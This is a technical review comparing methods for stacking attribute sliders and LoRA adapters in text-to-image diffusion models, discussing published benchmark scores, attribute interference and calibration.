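In a survey of 35 people, CharGen's sliders received 76 percent of preferences for edits of several attributes, while two tools of the time that take written instructions, Google's Gemini and InstructPix2Pix, received 12 percent each. For edits of a single attribute, Gemini led with 41 percent, compared with 31 percent for CharGen. The survey did not compare small stacks of sliders with large ones, and the paper's measure of similarity to the original image covers only single edits, with ten images per attribute.

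### Computing the direction without training

*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) computes a slider's training target during sampling, without an adapter. For the first k steps, the method uses only the ordinary prompt. It then runs the frozen network on the ordinary prompt and the two opposite prompts, and combines the three predictions as in the target for an age slider, but without the preservation prompts. A new attribute therefore needs no training. In the paper's tests, training each Concept Slider took 22 minutes, but generating a sample with FreeSliders took 9.5 seconds instead of 6.5.

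In a comparison on ten attributes with Stable Diffusion 1.4, FreeSliders changed the rest of the image much less than Concept Sliders did, with an average LPIPS of 0.018 against 0.062. It also had a slightly wider range (2.85 against 2.54), measured by how much the CLIP scores for the opposing prompts changed from one end of the slider to the other. The reported spread on each range score is about 0.8, so that difference may not be real. A good single slider evidently doesn't need a trained adapter, although this test did not count changes of race or gender.

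Ezra and colleagues also found that the same number on two sliders can produce very different amounts of change. Some attributes hardly change within the usual range of −3 to 3, while others reach their limit early or jump between settings. They wrote a procedure that finds each slider's limit and respaces the steps. It raised Concept Sliders' overall score, which combines range, preservation and smoothness, from 2.26 to 3.11. The procedure is slow because it generates 30 samples at each of 13 settings, or 390 images per attribute.

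Chen and colleagues had the same problem with their own adapters. Calibrating the sliders reduced the spread in their effects at the end settings from 63-fold to about 2-fold. These results make a count of sliders hard to interpret, because two stacks of ten with every α set to 1 could differ greatly in how far they push the model. Calibrating each slider alone may not be enough, since a setting that is safe by itself can be too strong in a stack. Testing combinations directly soon becomes impractical, because 13 settings per slider give 169 combinations for two sliders and 2,197 for three.

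Ezra and colleagues show age and smile changing together in one figure and leave a more systematic treatment of combinations to future work. Extending their formula to n sliders would add n differences, each needing two runs of the network. Fifty sliders would take 101 runs per step, so the method is practical only for small stacks.

Small stacks would be enough for a useful experiment, however. FreeSliders' directions interact only from one denoising step to the next, whereas stacked adapters also affect each other inside the network. Running both methods on the same two to five attributes, with matched strengths and the same preservation prompts, would show how much interference comes from combining weights and how much was already present in the directions.

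## Vectors added to text embeddings and internal activations

Concept Sliders change the network's weights. Several other methods instead add a vector to the text embedding or to an internal activation. Developers have combined up to six attributes on one person this way, but the evidence that such combinations work is mostly example images.

### The bottleneck of the U-Net

In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (2022), Kwon, Jeong and Uh edited images by adding a vector Δh to the activations at the narrow middle of the U-Net, called h-space. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) gives the example of a difference vector that adds a smile.

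The vector affects only part of each denoising step. A deterministic sampler first estimates the clean image from the noise prediction ε, then puts a smaller amount of noise back:

P = (xₜ − bₜ ε) / aₜ

xₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₁ P + bₜ₋₁ ε

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) describes how Kwon and colleagues compute P with the altered activations h + Δh, but use the ordinary h to compute the noise they add back.

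For example, if aₜ² rises from 0.50 to 0.52 in one step and Δh changes ε by 1, the clean-image part of the update changes by −0.72. Using the same altered ε for the noise added back would contribute +0.69, cancelling most of the edit within the step and leaving a change of only −0.03.

*GeoNaviDiff* (2026) describes a sampler that applies the h-space edit from the start of sampling to a chosen step and adds fresh noise in the final steps. Edits in h-space therefore act while the layout is still forming, when Concept Sliders are normally off.

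A program can combine two directions by replacing h with h + α₁Δh₁ + α₂Δh₂. As with stacked adapters, their effects on the image may not add. *Discovering Interpretable Directions* points out that the bottleneck does not fully determine the image. Two vectors that are perpendicular in h-space can therefore still interfere elsewhere in the image.

*FluxSpace* (Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag, 2024) argues that bottleneck features can be highly entangled and that h-space methods have had limited use on large text-to-image models. Its published scores do not include an h-space method, so they do not measure this entanglement. The argument also does not imply any particular limit on how many directions h-space can take.

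### Prompt Sliders: one learned word per attribute

In *Prompt Sliders for Fine-Grained Control, Editing and Erasing of Concepts*, Sridhar and Vasconcelos (2024) learn a new word for each attribute. The word is an embedding S of 768 numbers, which the user multiplies by a strength α and appends to the prompt. The training target is the same as for Concept Sliders, including the preservation prompts, except that α multiplies the added difference. Training draws α at random between 0 and 3 and adjusts S so that the frozen model's prediction for the prompt with αS matches this target. Each word takes about 3 KB to store, compared with 8,922 KB for a Concept Sliders adapter, and also works in other models with the same text encoder.

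For their largest combination, Sridhar and Vasconcelos start from "A photo of a person" and append words for age, smiling, chubbiness, curly hair, long hair and muscularity. They conclude from the pictures that the embeddings are well separated, even for curly and long hair. Their evidence is one sequence of example images. They don't give the strengths or count unrequested changes.

Sources disagree on whether a user can set the six strengths separately. Sridhar and Vasconcelos say that each attribute has its own weight. The CompSlider team, which trains its own sliders jointly, says that all six strengths must share one value. The equations in the Prompt Sliders paper support Sridhar and Vasconcelos. Because α multiplies a single attribute's embedding before it enters the text encoder, a prompt can contain both α₁S₁ and α₂S₂ with different values of α. However, none of the paper's examples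 shows two attributes at different stated strengths. A program with one strength setting for the whole prompt would behave as the CompSlider team describes, but that would be a limit of the program, not the method.

Giving each word its own strength setting would not guarantee that the words could be adjusted independently. CLIP's text encoder is causal, meaning that each word's output depends on the words before it. If "smiling" comes after "age" in the prompt, changing the strength of "age" also changes the encoder's output for "smiling", so word order can matter. Setting a word's strength to zero may not restore the original picture, because a word with a zero embedding still takes up a place in the prompt unless the program removes it.

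The measurements cover single attributes. On 100 prompts with Stable Diffusion XL, the CLIP score was 28.90 for the unmodified model, 30.00 with Prompt Sliders and 28.52 with Concept Sliders. Oddly, Concept Sliders scored below the unmodified model. Sridhar and Vasconcelos say that those sliders need careful tuning, so the comparison may understate what they can do. The evaluation does not include LPIPS or any other measure of how much the rest of the image changed.

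Distortion at high strengths is visible in the examples. Turning up curly hair changed the person's pose considerably, while turning up age made only minor changes to the background. (CompSlider's authors later measured how much Prompt Sliders' attributes affect each other.)

### Changing one person among several

A Concept Slider for age makes everyone in the picture older. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (Baumann, Krause et al., 2025) presents a method for changing one person at a time. For the prompt "A close-up photo of a man and a woman sitting on a bench", the method adds an age vector to the text encoder's output for "man" but not for "woman".

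This works because the encoder collects much of a subject's description in the vector for its noun, and the diffusion model uses that vector mainly to draw that subject. The simplest way to find a direction is to compare the same noun in two prompts:

Δ = e("old man")[man] − e("man")[man]

Here e is the encoder's output, and the square brackets select the vector for "man". Baumann and colleagues average this difference over many pairs of prompts. The resulting vectors work but have side effects. For example, their direction for a car's price also turned the car to face the other way.

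They therefore also train a version of Δ. Training compares the model's noise predictions with and without the adjective, and adjusts Δ until adding λΔ to the noun's embedding changes the prediction by λ times that difference. The target resembles a Concept Slider's, but training changes only one vector per attribute.

The first version of the paper (2024) compares the two kinds of direction at strengths from −5 to 5, with 100 images per attribute at each strength. Both kinds performed about equally well when increasing an attribute. Decreasing an attribute with the simple differences was difficult to do without substantially changing the rest of the image.

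Even an accurate direction can affect the surroundings. Aging a woman on a sofa also changed the sofa and the plants behind her, because the model has learned which rooms go with which people. Leaving the vector out for the first 10 of 50 steps reduced these side effects for the same amount of attribute change.

To give one person several attributes, the program adds the vectors to the same noun, in any order. The first version shows this in grids of example images that each vary two attributes from −2 to 2. Other examples change one attribute on each of two people over the same range.

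According to the 2025 text, users can adjust several attributes of one subject without interference, but some of the earlier examples contradict this. Adding make-up to an older person substantially reduced the wrinkles, and the ages of a man and a woman in the same picture were slightly correlated. Baumann and colleagues attribute both effects to what the model has learned about realistic images. That is plausible, since make-up does hide wrinkles, but a user who has already set the age may want the wrinkles to stay.

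The first version also says that the method tends to mix up attributes between subjects, as the underlying diffusion model does. It does not report how often this happens when both people have vectors, so the grids show that combinations can work but not how reliably. The 2025 version adds tests of whether an edit affects only its intended subject.

Larger combinations may fail because the embedding space is smooth only near real words. When Baumann and colleagues moved gradually from the embedding of "car" to that of "suv", the image changed smoothly, but between "car" and "frog", a small movement at one point changed it drastically. Adding many vectors to one noun could push its embedding across a similar boundary.

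Training applied one vector at a time, at strengths of up to 5. By a rough calculation, combining vectors at strength 2 might therefore start to matter at seven vectors, if they are perpendicular and equal in length. Two would move the noun 2.8 vector lengths, six would move it 4.9 and seven 5.3. On these assumptions, the published grids stay well within the distance that training covered, although they combine directions that training never did. If the vectors pointed the same way, three at strength 2 would move the noun 6 vector lengths, which is beyond the training range.

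### FluxSpace: attention outputs in a transformer

Flux, a newer image model, uses a transformer instead of the U-Net. In many of its layers, text and image exchange information in both directions, so the text vectors change as they pass through the network. Dalva and colleagues add their directions to the outputs of these attention layers.

For an edit such as "eyeglasses", the program computes the attention output three times: with the original prompt, with the edit phrase and with no prompt. Call these l, l_e and l_∅. It removes the part of l_e that points along l_∅, then adds what remains:

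l′ = l_e − [(l_e · l_∅) / ‖l_∅‖²] l_∅

l̂ = l + λl′

The unprompted output represents what the layer computes from the picture alone, so subtracting its component should leave mostly what the phrase contributes. A mask then limits the edit to locations that respond strongly to the phrase.

This projection would not stop two edits from interfering. Suppose the unprompted output is (1, 0, 0), the output for eyeglasses is (2, 1, 0) and the output for age is (2, 0.6, 0.8). The cosine between eyeglasses and age is 0.92. After the projection, the vectors are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the cosine is still 0.6. The projection removes only the component that each edit shares with the unprompted output, so the two edits still overlap. The masks would also overlap around the eyes, where both glasses and signs of age appear.

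FluxSpace has a separate control for style, which changes the *pooled embedding*, a single vector that summarises the whole prompt:

ĉ = (1 − λ_c)c + λ_c c′

where c is the original summary and c′ is the edit's, after a similar projection. At the usual setting of 0.5, the original summary keeps only half its weight. If several style edits shared such an average, each would weaken the others or leave less of the original prompt.

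The published scores cover eyeglasses and smiles separately, on 60 images. For eyeglasses, FluxSpace preserved the original picture best, with an image similarity of 0.940 measured using DINO, a network trained to recognise visual content. LEDITS++ scored 0.918 and Concept Sliders on Flux 0.786. However, FluxSpace's images matched the requested text less well than those of LEDITS++ (0.318 against 0.372). Fifty participants rated the edits from 1 to 5 for how well they made the requested change and preserved the face. FluxSpace averaged 4.19 and Concept Sliders 3.34.

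In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) ran FluxSpace's released code at a strength of 5 on a broader set of edits and found that it often made little or no visible change, especially to style or to the whole scene. FluxSpace may therefore preserve images well partly because its edits are weak. Weak edits would also make a combination look cleaner than it would at useful strengths.

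### Averaged differences between prompts

Ekin and Gandelsman's own method changes the text embedding and needs no training. A language model writes 100 pairs of sentences that differ only in the attribute, such as "a smiling person" and "a frowning person". For each side of the pairs, the method averages the text encoder's vectors for the words that express the attribute. It subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1. It then multiplies this vector by a strength and adds it to the embeddings of certain words in the user's prompt.

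The direction inherits any bias in the sentences. When the pairs contrasted young women with old men, the age vector also changed the person's gender. Using "person" on both sides, and averaging only the words "young" and "old", gave a cleaner edit.

The result also depends on which words in the user's prompt the vector is added to. A second language model selects these words, usually choosing the noun when the prompt doesn't mention the attribute being edited. Ekin and Gandelsman compared this with adding the vector to every word or only to the first word. They measured success by the increase in a vision-language model's score for the requested edit, and measured change to the picture with DreamSim, a distance trained to match human judgements of similarity.

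| Words changed | Edit success | DreamSim distance |
|---|---|---|
| First word only | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Selected words | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| All words | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Adding the vector to every word instead of selected words raised the success score by about a sixth but changed the picture 70 percent more. When several edits are combined, vectors added to every word would also overlap, whereas vectors added to selected words can at least keep edits to different subjects separate.

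With the selected words, the method did about as well as Concept Sliders on the same Flux model. Concept Sliders scored 0.36 and FluxSpace scored 0.15. These scores are for single edits on 198 prompts, so they do not measure how many vectors can be added to a prompt.

The usable strength varies from prompt to prompt, so the program searches for it. It generates images at several strengths, adjusts the spacing until neighbouring images differ by similar amounts, and discards those too close to the original or too far from it. For local edits such as a smile, it keeps images whose DreamSim distance from the original is between 0.05 and 0.15. On average, the search generates about 14 images and takes about 26 seconds.

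As with calibrated Concept Sliders, a range found for one vector alone may be too wide when a second vector is also active. The program could search for the second vector's range with the first one active. This would take about 14 more images per attribute, far fewer than testing every combination. However, the ranges might depend on the order of the searches.

Ekin and Gandelsman also compared their vectors with those from SAEdit, which finds directions with a separately trained network. The cosine between the two methods' vectors was 0.03 for "smile" and −0.01 for "anime". Two almost perpendicular vectors can therefore represent the same attribute, although SAEdit's edits were weaker on average and the comparison covers only two concepts. Adding both smile vectors would probably produce a stronger smile, despite their near-zero cosine. For the same reason, a near-zero cosine between an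 age vector and a smile vector is weak evidence that the two will not interfere in the image.

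## Stacks of two to five content adapters

Most of the slider combinations described so far come with example pictures and few scores. Better measurements exist for *content adapters*, LoRA adapters that each teach a model one particular character, garment, style, background or object. They make the same kind of low-rank weight change as sliders, but users normally leave them at a fixed strength. Several groups have scored them in stacks of two to five.

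### Merging, switching and averaging

*Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of using k content adapters in one image. *Merging* adds all the adapters' weight changes to the model, as a stack of Concept Sliders does.

*Switching* keeps only one adapter active at a time and moves to the next every five denoising steps. With five adapters and 100 steps, each adapter is active for 20 steps. Changing adapters at every step distorted the images. Starting with the character adapter gave the best results, while starting with the style adapter was slightly worse than a random order. This is consistent with the early steps fixing the layout.

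*Averaging*, which Zhong and colleagues call LoRA Composite, runs the network separately with each adapter attached and takes the mean of the guided noise predictions:

ε̃ = (1/k) Σᵢ [εᵢ(x, ∅) + s (εᵢ(x, c) − εᵢ(x, ∅))]

Here εᵢ is the prediction with adapter i attached, and c is the full prompt, which mentions every element. Five adapters need ten runs per step.

The three methods also differ in how strongly each adapter acts. In the tests, merging added every adapter at a scale of 0.8, so the total change grew with k. Averaging gives each adapter's prediction a weight of 1/k, and switching gives each adapter 1/k of the steps. Comparing the methods therefore partly means comparing strong stacks with weak ones.

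### The ComposLoRA test

Zhong and colleagues built a test set called ComposLoRA from 22 public adapters, half for realistic images and half for anime. Each half has three characters and two each of clothes (such as a school uniform), styles (film grain), backgrounds (a forest) and objects (an umbrella). Every set contains one character and at most one adapter from each other category. This gives 48 sets of two adapters, 144 of three, 192 of four and 96 of five. No set combines two characters or two outfits, so the test leaves out the most direct conflicts.

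GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, scored the images in pairs from 0 to 10. For composition, it was told to deduct three points for a missing or wrong element and one for a wrong feature, such as hair colour. For image quality, it was told to deduct three points for each deformity. The average score was above 8.5 with two adapters and around 6 with five.

Some of that drop may come from the judge having more elements to mark down, not only from interference. Two adapters lost about 1.5 points, or 0.75 each. At that rate, five would lose 3.75 points and score 6.25, close to the reported figure. This estimate is rough because deformities don't necessarily increase with the number of elements.

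Interference shows more clearly when the sampler has fewer steps. Zhong and colleagues repeated the test with LCM-LoRA, an add-on that produces an image in eight or nine steps. The composition scores were:

| Method | Two adapters | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 7.52 | 5.16 | 3.49 |
| Switching | 8.08 | 6.39 | 5.08 |
| Averaging | 8.13 | 6.07 | 4.53 |

With four adapters, all three methods scored well below the level expected if each adapter lost as many points as in a stack of two. That level would have been about 5.0 for merging and about 6.2 for the other two methods.

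In the full-length test, merging scored nearly as well as switching with two adapters, but 1.32 points lower with five. Merged pictures lost detail and contained deformed fingers and objects. With five adapters, switching beat merging on composition in 69 percent of comparisons, and averaging did so in 55 percent. On image quality, averaging beat merging in 56 percent of comparisons, and switching did so in 46 percent.

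The order in which GPT-4V saw the images affected these win rates. Switching won 60 percent of composition comparisons when its image came second and 51 percent when it came first, so Zhong and colleagues averaged the results over both orders. Two graduate students who rated 120 images also preferred switching and averaging to merging. Their ratings had a correlation of about 0.45 with GPT-4V's and close to zero with CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between an image and its prompt.

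### Faces survive better than other content

A judge that reads a list of features can confirm that a woman has short red hair, but not that she is the intended woman. In *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting*, Tsoumplekas, Bounareli and Argyriou (2026) therefore cropped each concept out of the generated image, measured its similarity to the closest reference photograph with DINOv2 (a later version of the DINO network), and averaged the scores over the concepts. For characters, they also used ArcFace, a face-recognition network. They tested the realistic half of ComposLoRA.

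| Method | All concepts, two adapters | All concepts, five | Face, two adapters | Face, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 53.80 | 47.49 | 51.80 | 50.90 |
| Averaging | 50.59 | 45.42 | 55.79 | 50.74 |
| CMLoRA | 51.39 | 41.05 | 52.32 | 48.85 |
| W-Switch | 54.20 | 48.03 | 53.57 | 52.68 |
| W-Composite | 53.70 | 44.98 | 54.11 | 52.05 |

With only the character adapter active, the face score was 55.07. Adding four more adapters therefore lowered W-Switch's face score by about 4 percent. The score for all concepts fell further, though part of that drop may come from a change in the mix of crops being averaged. Faces make up half the crops with two adapters but only a fifth with five, when the rest include backgrounds and styles that may be harder to match to a photograph.

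The last two rows show Tsoumplekas and colleagues' own methods, which give more weight to adapters whose trigger words matter more in the prompt. W-Composite uses these weights in the average, and W-Switch uses them to divide the steps among the adapters. W-Switch also reserves the last five steps for the character, which raised its average face score from 52.63 to 53.06.

*Cached Multi-Lora Composition for Multi-Concept Image Generation* (2025) introduces CMLoRA, which analyses which adapters contribute most at different spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine texture. It gives the dominant adapters priority and reuses stored results from earlier steps for the others.

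### LoRAtorio and the trouble with CLIPScore

Averaging gives each adapter the same weight everywhere, so the umbrella adapter influences the face as much as the character adapter does. *LoRAtorio* (Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki, 2025) lets the weights vary across the image. At each step, it compares every adapter's noise prediction with the unmodified model's in patches of 2 × 2 latent locations. The adapter whose prediction differs most gets the most weight in that patch. The method relies on the observation that an adapter changes the model's prediction little when the prompt is unrelated to the adapter's training images.

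Foteinopoulou and colleagues report these CLIPScores on the whole of ComposLoRA:

| Method | Two adapters | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 35.01 | 34.93 | 34.38 | 33.81 |
| Merging | 33.73 | 34.14 | 33.40 | 32.36 |
| Switching | 35.39 | 35.11 | 34.48 | 33.48 |
| Averaging | 35.07 | 34.08 | 34.80 | 32.58 |
| CMLoRA | 35.42 | 35.22 | 35.21 | 34.34 |
| MultLFG | 36.57 | 36.13 | 36.18 | 35.92 |
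| LoRAtorio | 35.24 | 36.43 | 37.14 | 36.63 |

*MultLFG* (2025) guides the combination separately at different spatial frequencies, which slows sampling. Foteinopoulou and colleagues emphasise that only LoRAtorio's score does not decline as adapters are added.

The table is weak evidence for that claim. The model with no adapters scores higher than merging for every number of elements, though it has never learned the particular characters and clothes. The score can also rise with the number of elements when no adapters are combined. On Flux, the same paper reports that the model without adapters rose from 33.1 on two-element prompts to 38.6 on five-element ones.

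The baseline scores are uncertain too. On the realistic half, the LoRAtorio figures imply that the score for switching fell from 35.5 with two adapters to 32.8 with five. Tsoumplekas and colleagues, using the same base model and main settings, found that it rose from 34.9 to 37.5. LoRAtorio's own score on that half rose by a similar amount, so its apparent ability to handle larger stacks may not be unusual.

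Human raters saw a smaller difference between the methods. In Foteinopoulou and colleagues' human evaluation, LoRAtorio scored 7.64 out of 10 for integrating the elements, switching 7.57, plain merging 6.83 and CMLoRA 5.63. In Tsoumplekas and colleagues' survey of 16 people, W-Switch was the favourite in 47 percent of trials, switching in 14 percent and CMLoRA in 8 percent. But the vision-language model in the same study rated CMLoRA slightly above switching. No study has compared W-Switch and LoRAtorio directly.

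In LoRAtorio, Foteinopoulou and colleagues also tested much larger stacks by loading all the available adapters, including those the prompt did not need. Merging then produced incoherent images, and its CLIPScore fell to about 27. Each half of ComposLoRA has eleven adapters, so this was presumably a stack of eleven at a scale of 0.8. Gandikota and colleagues' fifty-slider pictures stayed coherent with far more adapters, so the limit cannot depend on the number of adapters alone. LoRAtorio chose the most relevant adapters from the full pool at each step and scored 35.9 on average.

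### Averaging the weights

Much of merging's poor record may come from its strength. Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *LoRASpace*, tested a method that stores a whole pool of adapters in one shared set of directions and drops the least important ones. It runs the network once per prediction, like merging, but multiplies each of N adapters by 1/N. On 11 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, in stacks of two to five, the results were:

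| Method | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Share of wins, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging at full weight | 33.60 | 0.760 | 21.9% |
| Averaging predictions | 35.27 | 0.953 | 29.5% |
| LoRASpace | 36.01 | 1.041 | 48.6% |

(ImageReward is a network trained to predict human preferences.)

The gain most likely comes from the factor 1/N, which turns the sum of the adapters' weights into an average. Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues partly credit the gain to dropping the minor directions, but in their own measurements on a second pool, for Stable Diffusion XL, dropping those directions changed the combined weights by less than 1 percent. Two simpler variants that also averaged the weights matched LoRASpace, even though one used no shared set of directions. Running the full sum, the plain average and several scales in between would test this explanation.

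The difference between summing and averaging adapters grows quickly as more are added. If five adapters have equal, perpendicular effects, their sum moves the model 2.2 times as far as one adapter, and their average moves it only 0.45 times as far. On the Stable Diffusion XL pool, LoRASpace's lead in CLIPScore over averaged predictions also grew, from 0.17 with two adapters to 1.37 with six. That pool includes adapters for an angry expression and a lighting effect, which resemble slider attributes.

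A weaker stack also stays closer to the unmodified model, which already scores well on CLIPScore. None of these three measures compares the generated images with reference pictures of each adapter's subject. The averaged stack may therefore score better partly because it contains less of what each adapter was meant to add.

### Two subjects in the same place

Some combinations fail with only two adapters. *Contrastive Test-Time Composition of Multiple LoRA Models for Image Generation* (2024) gives the example of an adapter for a particular cat combined with one for a plush penguin. An existing method for combining adapters drew either two cats or two penguins, which did not resemble the intended subjects. Both adapters supply the main subject of the picture, and either can fill both places. ComposLoRA excludes such pairs because it allows only one adapter per category.

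*Mix-of-Show* (2023) addresses this problem, along with the loss of identity when separately trained adapters are fused into one model. Summing the weights was not enough, so the method has three steps. First, it trains each adapter in a modified form, ED-LoRA, which stores more of the concept in its word embedding. Next, a central computer fuses the adapters by optimisation. Finally, a regional sampler controls which concept appears in which part of the picture. The method can then generate scenes with several characters and objects. The number of concepts stored in the fused model is separate from the number that appear together in one image, and a single count can confuse the two.

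### Perpendicular adapters

If adapters interfere because their weight changes overlap, keeping the changes perpendicular should reduce the interference. In the notation W₀ + BA, *Orthogonal Adaptation for Modular Customization of Diffusion Models* (2023) fixes a different A for each adapter before training, with these matrices nearly perpendicular to each other, and trains only B. People can then train adapters separately and add them together later.

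Suppose that in a single layer, every row of A₁ is perpendicular to every row of A₂. If an input x is a combination of the rows of A₁, then A₂x = 0, so the second adapter adds nothing. But a real input can have components along the rows of both matrices, and then both adapters add to the output.

Large adapters may also have too little room to be perpendicular to one another. The 17 adapters in the LoRASpace pool for Stable Diffusion XL have a combined rank of 1,792, which is more than the width of most layers, so they cannot all be perpendicular in those layers. By comparison, fifty Concept Sliders of rank 4 need only 200 dimensions.

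Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested whether perpendicular changes keep the adapters' meanings separate. Their method, Orthogonal Monte Carlo Dropout, works on each adapter's output at a layer instead of on its weights. For two adapters, a random mask m assigns each entry of the output to one adapter or the other:

output = W₀h + 2m ⊙ (ΔW₁h) + 2(1 − m) ⊙ (ΔW₂h)

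Here h is the layer's input, ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the two weight changes, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The factor of 2 makes up for the half of each output that the mask removes. No entry receives output from both adapters, so the two contributions are exactly perpendicular. As a control, Zhang and colleagues used ordinary dropout, which gives each adapter an independent mask, so the surviving entries can overlap.

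The researchers trained adapters for 30 objects and animals and made four images for each of the 435 pairs, or 1,740 images per method. Five raters chose which of two images better represented both concepts, and the majority decided each case. The raters preferred direct merging to the perpendicular version of dropout in 81.3 percent of cases and to ordinary dropout in 84.0 percent. They preferred the perpendicular version to ordinary dropout in only 52.7 percent. Direct merging also scored best on five automatic measures of image quality, with the perpendicular version slightly ahead of ordinary dropout.

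Perpendicular outputs therefore brought little or no gain in how well the images showed both concepts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some interaction between adapters may even improve the picture. The loss of quality could also come from the masks, because keeping half the entries and doubling them makes each contribution about 1.4 times as long. If two outputs of length 1 were already perpendicular, direct merging would move the layer's output by about 1.4 and the masked version would move it by 2. The comparison with ordinary dropout controls for this difference, and the advantage of perpendicularity almost disappears in that comparison.

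The experiment does not settle the question for Orthogonal Adaptation, because its adapters are trained under the constraint instead of having random entries removed afterwards. The experiment also covers only pairs of adapters. Combining ten would require masks that remove 90 percent of each adapter's output, and masking at that rate made even a single adapter's images noticeably worse.

### Which results apply to sliders

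Total strength should affect sliders as it does content adapters, since both add to the same weights in the same way. Averaging is a less suitable remedy for sliders, because it makes each one weaker than the user set it. Sliders should therefore be compared by any damage they cause at equal attribute change.

The result on perpendicular outputs probably applies to sliders too, because Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't require the adapters to represent objects, although a test with age and smile would be more direct. The finding that the character should come first is less relevant because it concerns layout, and Concept Sliders normally switch on after the layout has formed.

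Methods that divide the image into regions are the least useful for combining sliders. LoRAtorio can give an umbrella adapter and a face adapter separate areas because the objects occupy different patches, but an age slider and a smile slider both change the mouth. There, LoRAtorio's rule would favour whichever slider changes the prediction more, so a strong age setting could suppress a subtle smile. Sliders should still rarely replace each other outright, because a face can be both old and smiling, whereas one animal cannot be both the cat and the penguin. The more likely failure is that an attribute appears more weakly or strongly than intended, which a judge that only checks for missing elements would not detect.

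## Sliders trained to work together

Most of the methods so far train each direction alone, so the model doesn't run with several at once until a user combines them. Newer methods take the other sliders into account during training. CompSlider trains one network on random combinations of sixteen attributes. SliderSpace finds a set of sliders meant to differ from one another, and SliderEdit++ penalises any two sliders that change the model's output in similar ways. CompSlider has the clearest result, with about half the attribute bleed of separately trained sliders, but its test moves only one slider at a time.

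### CompSlider: one network for sixteen attributes

*CompSlider* (Zhu, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) traces attribute bleed to an imbalance in the training photographs. If the young people in them smile more than the old people, a network that learns about age also learns to link youth with smiling. CompSlider therefore takes all the slider values at once and also trains on combinations that are rare in the photographs.

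Zhu and colleagues start from an image model with two inputs, a text prompt and the CLIP embedding of a source image. The embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers, influences the style and structure of the new picture. CompSlider generates such an embedding from the prompt and sixteen slider values between 0 and 1, so no source image is needed. The image model then draws the picture with its weights unchanged. The sliders cover age, beard, smile, surprise, sadness, anger, five hair colours, two kinds of head rotation, tone, the number of objects in the scene, and a shift from photograph to vector graphic.

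CompSlider is also a diffusion model, with 277 million parameters, but it denoises embeddings instead of pictures. Its training data are about 3 million images with captions. Classifiers score each image for the sixteen attributes, and these scores serve as its slider values. Training combines three losses:

- The *diffusion loss* compares the generated embedding with the training image's real one. It teaches the network what each attribute looks like, along with any correlations in the data.
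- The *disentanglement loss* uses a second, random set of slider values, which might describe an angry old man with red hair. No matching photograph is available, so CompSlider generates one embedding for the image's own values and one for the random values. A small classifier then estimates from the two embeddings how far each slider has moved, choosing among 20 ranges. Both networks train to reduce the classifier's error.
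- The *structure loss* penalises differences between the two embeddings when the slider values differ by at most 0.1. A small movement of a slider should therefore change the picture only a little.

Training runs for 20,000 rounds of 2,048 examples, or about 41 million examples. With only five levels per slider, sixteen sliders have about 153 billion combinations, so training can cover very few of them. But any two sliders have only 25 combinations, and uniform sampling would cover each more than a million times. CompSlider therefore has ample opportunity to learn how pairs of attributes interact, but has to generalise to larger combinations.

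The disentanglement loss makes each slider's value recoverable from the embeddings, but this doesn't guarantee that the sliders are independent. In the earlier sketch with a cosine of 0.6, moving the age slider by 1 also raises the smile level by 0.6. A classifier can still identify from these two levels that only the age slider moved, because no other pair of settings produces them. The loss would therefore permit this side effect, and only measurements can show how well the loss works in practice.

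### Random combinations reduce bleed

Zhu and colleagues tested age and the four emotions on 300 prompts that each describe one person. They gave each slider five values, which makes 7,500 images. DeepFace, an open-source program for analysing faces, then scored the images. It played no part in training. They report four percentages:

- *entanglement*, the share of cases in which moving one slider changed another attribute's score
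- *continuity*, the share in which a higher slider value gave a higher score for the intended attribute
- *consistency*, the share in which DeepFace recognised the same person at different slider values
- *scope*, the difference in the intended attribute's score between the two ends of the slider.

Adding the losses one at a time gave these results:

| Training losses | Entanglement | Continuity | Consistency | Scope |
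|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion only | 36.68 | 68.96 | 63.21 | 42.06 |
| With disentanglement | 19.87 | 76.49 | 49.29 | 63.27 |
| With disentanglement and structure | 14.04 | 81.07 | 90.95 | 59.02 |

Putting all the sliders in one network does not by itself prevent entanglement. With only the diffusion loss, entanglement was 36.68 percent, higher than for Concept Sliders in the same study. The random combinations account for most of the improvement, but they also made the person's identity less consistent. DeepFace recognised the same person in only about half the cases until Zhu and colleagues added the structure loss.

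When Zhu and colleagues applied the structure loss to slider differences of up to 0.5 instead of 0.1, consistency rose to 96.44 percent but scope fell to 25.50.

### Comparison with separately trained sliders

On the same prompts, CompSlider had less entanglement than the other methods and also a wider scope:

| Method | Entanglement | Continuity | Consistency | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 28.99 | – | 88.47 | 49.46 |
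| Concept Sliders | 27.22 | 73.41 | 83.17 | 54.43 |
| Prompt Sliders | 24.31 | 61.17 | 80.23 | 46.25 |
| CompSlider | 14.04 | 81.07 | 90.95 | 59.02 |

CompSlider's sliders changed their own attributes the most, so weak edits cannot explain its low entanglement. Weaker edits may explain why Prompt Sliders had slightly less entanglement than Concept Sliders, since Prompt Sliders had the narrowest scope.

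The entanglement figures are hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues do not state how large a change in DeepFace's scores had to be to count. They must have ignored small changes, since the scores would shift slightly between almost any two pictures, and counting every shift would put all the methods near 100 percent. A stricter or looser cut-off would change all the percentages and perhaps the gaps between them.

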